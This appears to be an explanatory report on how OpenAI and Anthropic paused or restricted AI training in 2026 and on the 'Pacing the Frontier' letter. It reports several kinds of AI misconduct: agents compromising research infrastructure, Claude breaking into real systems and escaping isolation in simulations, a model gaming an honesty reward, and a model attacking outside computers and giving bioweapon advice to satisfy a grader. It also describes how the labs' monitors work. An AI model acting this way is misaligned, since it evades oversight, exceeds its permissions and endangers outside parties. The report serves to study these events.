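
OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with uncertain outcomes. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A task that takes a few days is several times longer. An intern that needs help can still fit OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but it is far from the researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

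By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If an agent takes eight hours to do a job that a person could do in one, that still counts as a full day of agent work.

OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens (pieces of text) that the agents produced. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a plan is usually much shorter than the code that carries it out. OpenAI also says directly that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, which is more useful evidence.

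The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so the increase isn't entirely due to agents. The company expects overall research to speed up less than these figures suggest, because tasks that agents can't do will take up a growing share of people's time.

None of these figures separates alignment from other AI research. Even if agents made OpenAI's researchers much faster overall, most of the gain could go to capabilities research.

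In June, Anthropic described a similar stage, writing that agents could already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It listed agents that could build and train models on their own as a future stage, dated "20XX?".

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026. The main measures they took between April and August were:

| What the company did | Stated cause | How long | Use of the time |
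|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Cheating, broken tasks and other faults in training | About a month, from April | It rebuilt the system and rechecked environments |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks | It strengthened isolation and monitoring |
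| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | The same two concerns | Until 28 August | It tested safeguards and alignment in smaller runs |
| OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model | Signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | From 7 August, until each job met new rules | It moved work to more secure systems |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Claude's unauthorised access to real computer systems | Several weeks in the summer | It built a monitor to catch escape attempts |

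OpenAI discovered that its agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with more restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that the two-week pause in reinforcement learning affected OpenAI's newest models, but other research and product work continued.

During and after the pause, OpenAI cut risky work off from the internet and expanded its monitoring. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

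The second concern was Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first such commitment by a leading developer over hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. The company had restarted its largest run four days earlier, after putting new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller runs.

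OpenAI also published data on how its researchers reacted to the restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the share of processors that certain training jobs used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which implies that the total fell by about 2%.

In any late slowdown, a rule that restricts one model may shift its computing power to others, so capability research can continue with slightly weaker systems. A developer that wants to use the time for alignment has to decide where the spare computing power goes. OpenAI partly did this when it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its more secure systems, but it did not report how much computing power that work received.

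### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic's problems with training began before the incidents it disclosed in July. In February, it noticed that an early version of its Mythos model was addressing an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier version. Bowman had proposed this procedure for aligning the first automated researchers.

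By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks and rewards a model practises on during reinforcement learning) faster than it could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and faults in the system had accidentally exposed models' private reasoning to training pressure. Anthropic therefore stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, though it did not stop training, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

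At about the same time, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most work on new features. One reason was that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual access controls.

In the summer, after Claude broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments and its tests of hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models train.

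Anthropic hadn't mentioned those training pauses when OpenAI announced its own. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. It disclosed those pauses less than two weeks later. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

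Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an experiment on the cause. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its isolated system, attacked other organisations' computers and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several released models behaved far less badly.

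The experiment supports one of Amodei's reasons for slowing late, which is that researchers can learn from recent models what goes wrong. But Anthropic didn't report that AI agents ran the experiment, so it isn't evidence that models were doing the alignment research during the pause.

### Did research ability trigger any of this?

All five measures in the table were responses to security incidents, hacking ability or faults in training. OpenAI came closest to giving research ability as a reason when it wrote that "rapid progress in our internal research" had added urgency to its work on safeguards, but it listed two security developments first. The conditions for resuming also concerned security and alignment.

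Automation also contributed indirectly, since Anthropic needed better security partly because so many agents were working inside the company. Agents have more ways to cause damage as a developer hands them more research, so a security pause may become necessary at about the time models become useful researchers. But a secure developer with equally good models would have had no reason to pause under these rules.

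Nine days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI announced that it had reached its research-intern goal. It did not slow down in response. OpenAI said the intern still needed a lot of supervision, so even someone who favoured a late slowdown could have thought it was too early to start one. But OpenAI also did not name a level of research ability at which it would stop.

Anthropic later adopted the rule closest to such a trigger, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research. The wait applies because a model could help build its successor. It does not require that an attack has occurred or that the model is good at alignment research.

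### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control how fast automated AI research advances.

The letter was about AI research by AI, unlike the pauses. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating this research, and that capabilities might then improve too fast for people to understand or control the results. They thought society might need the option to buy time, but that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

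The extra time would be for addressing new risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. The letter does not mention using AI to do alignment research. It presents automated research as the reason people may need to slow down, while supporters of a late slowdown also want to use such research during the slowdown.

The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures on the first day in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Clark and Leike from Anthropic, Pachocki and Mark Chen from OpenAI, Anca Dragan from Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An early count, which used LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had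 signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But the letter asks the government to act without committing the signatories to anything, including slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The letter also sets no threshold, length or condition for resuming. A company could sincerely support it and keep training at full speed until the tools exist. OpenAI's endorsement said only that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

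That limited request helped people with different views sign. Some thought a slowdown was already urgent, while Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when one would be necessary but wanted a plan for it. Similarly, supporters of an early pause and of a late slowdown could both want the tools, since neither plan works unless it can be enforced.

Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He welcomed the signatories' warning about automated research and their admission that society might need more time, but argued that ordinary security measures would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself. Thezvi agreed that the wording was soft and thought it was necessary to get so many signatures. Kokotajlo became more optimistic about a coordinated slowdown, partly because of the letter.

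A commenter quoted by thezvi gave a reason for slowing down late that isn't in the letter. He used to think slowing down was pointless, and still thought a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind about slowing down now after seeing how much agents helped the best alignment researchers he knew, and thought another six months "might decide how this goes". The experiments by Chen and colleagues make that speed-up plausible for problems with a good test, but the evidence he offers for the rest of alignment research is still anecdotal.
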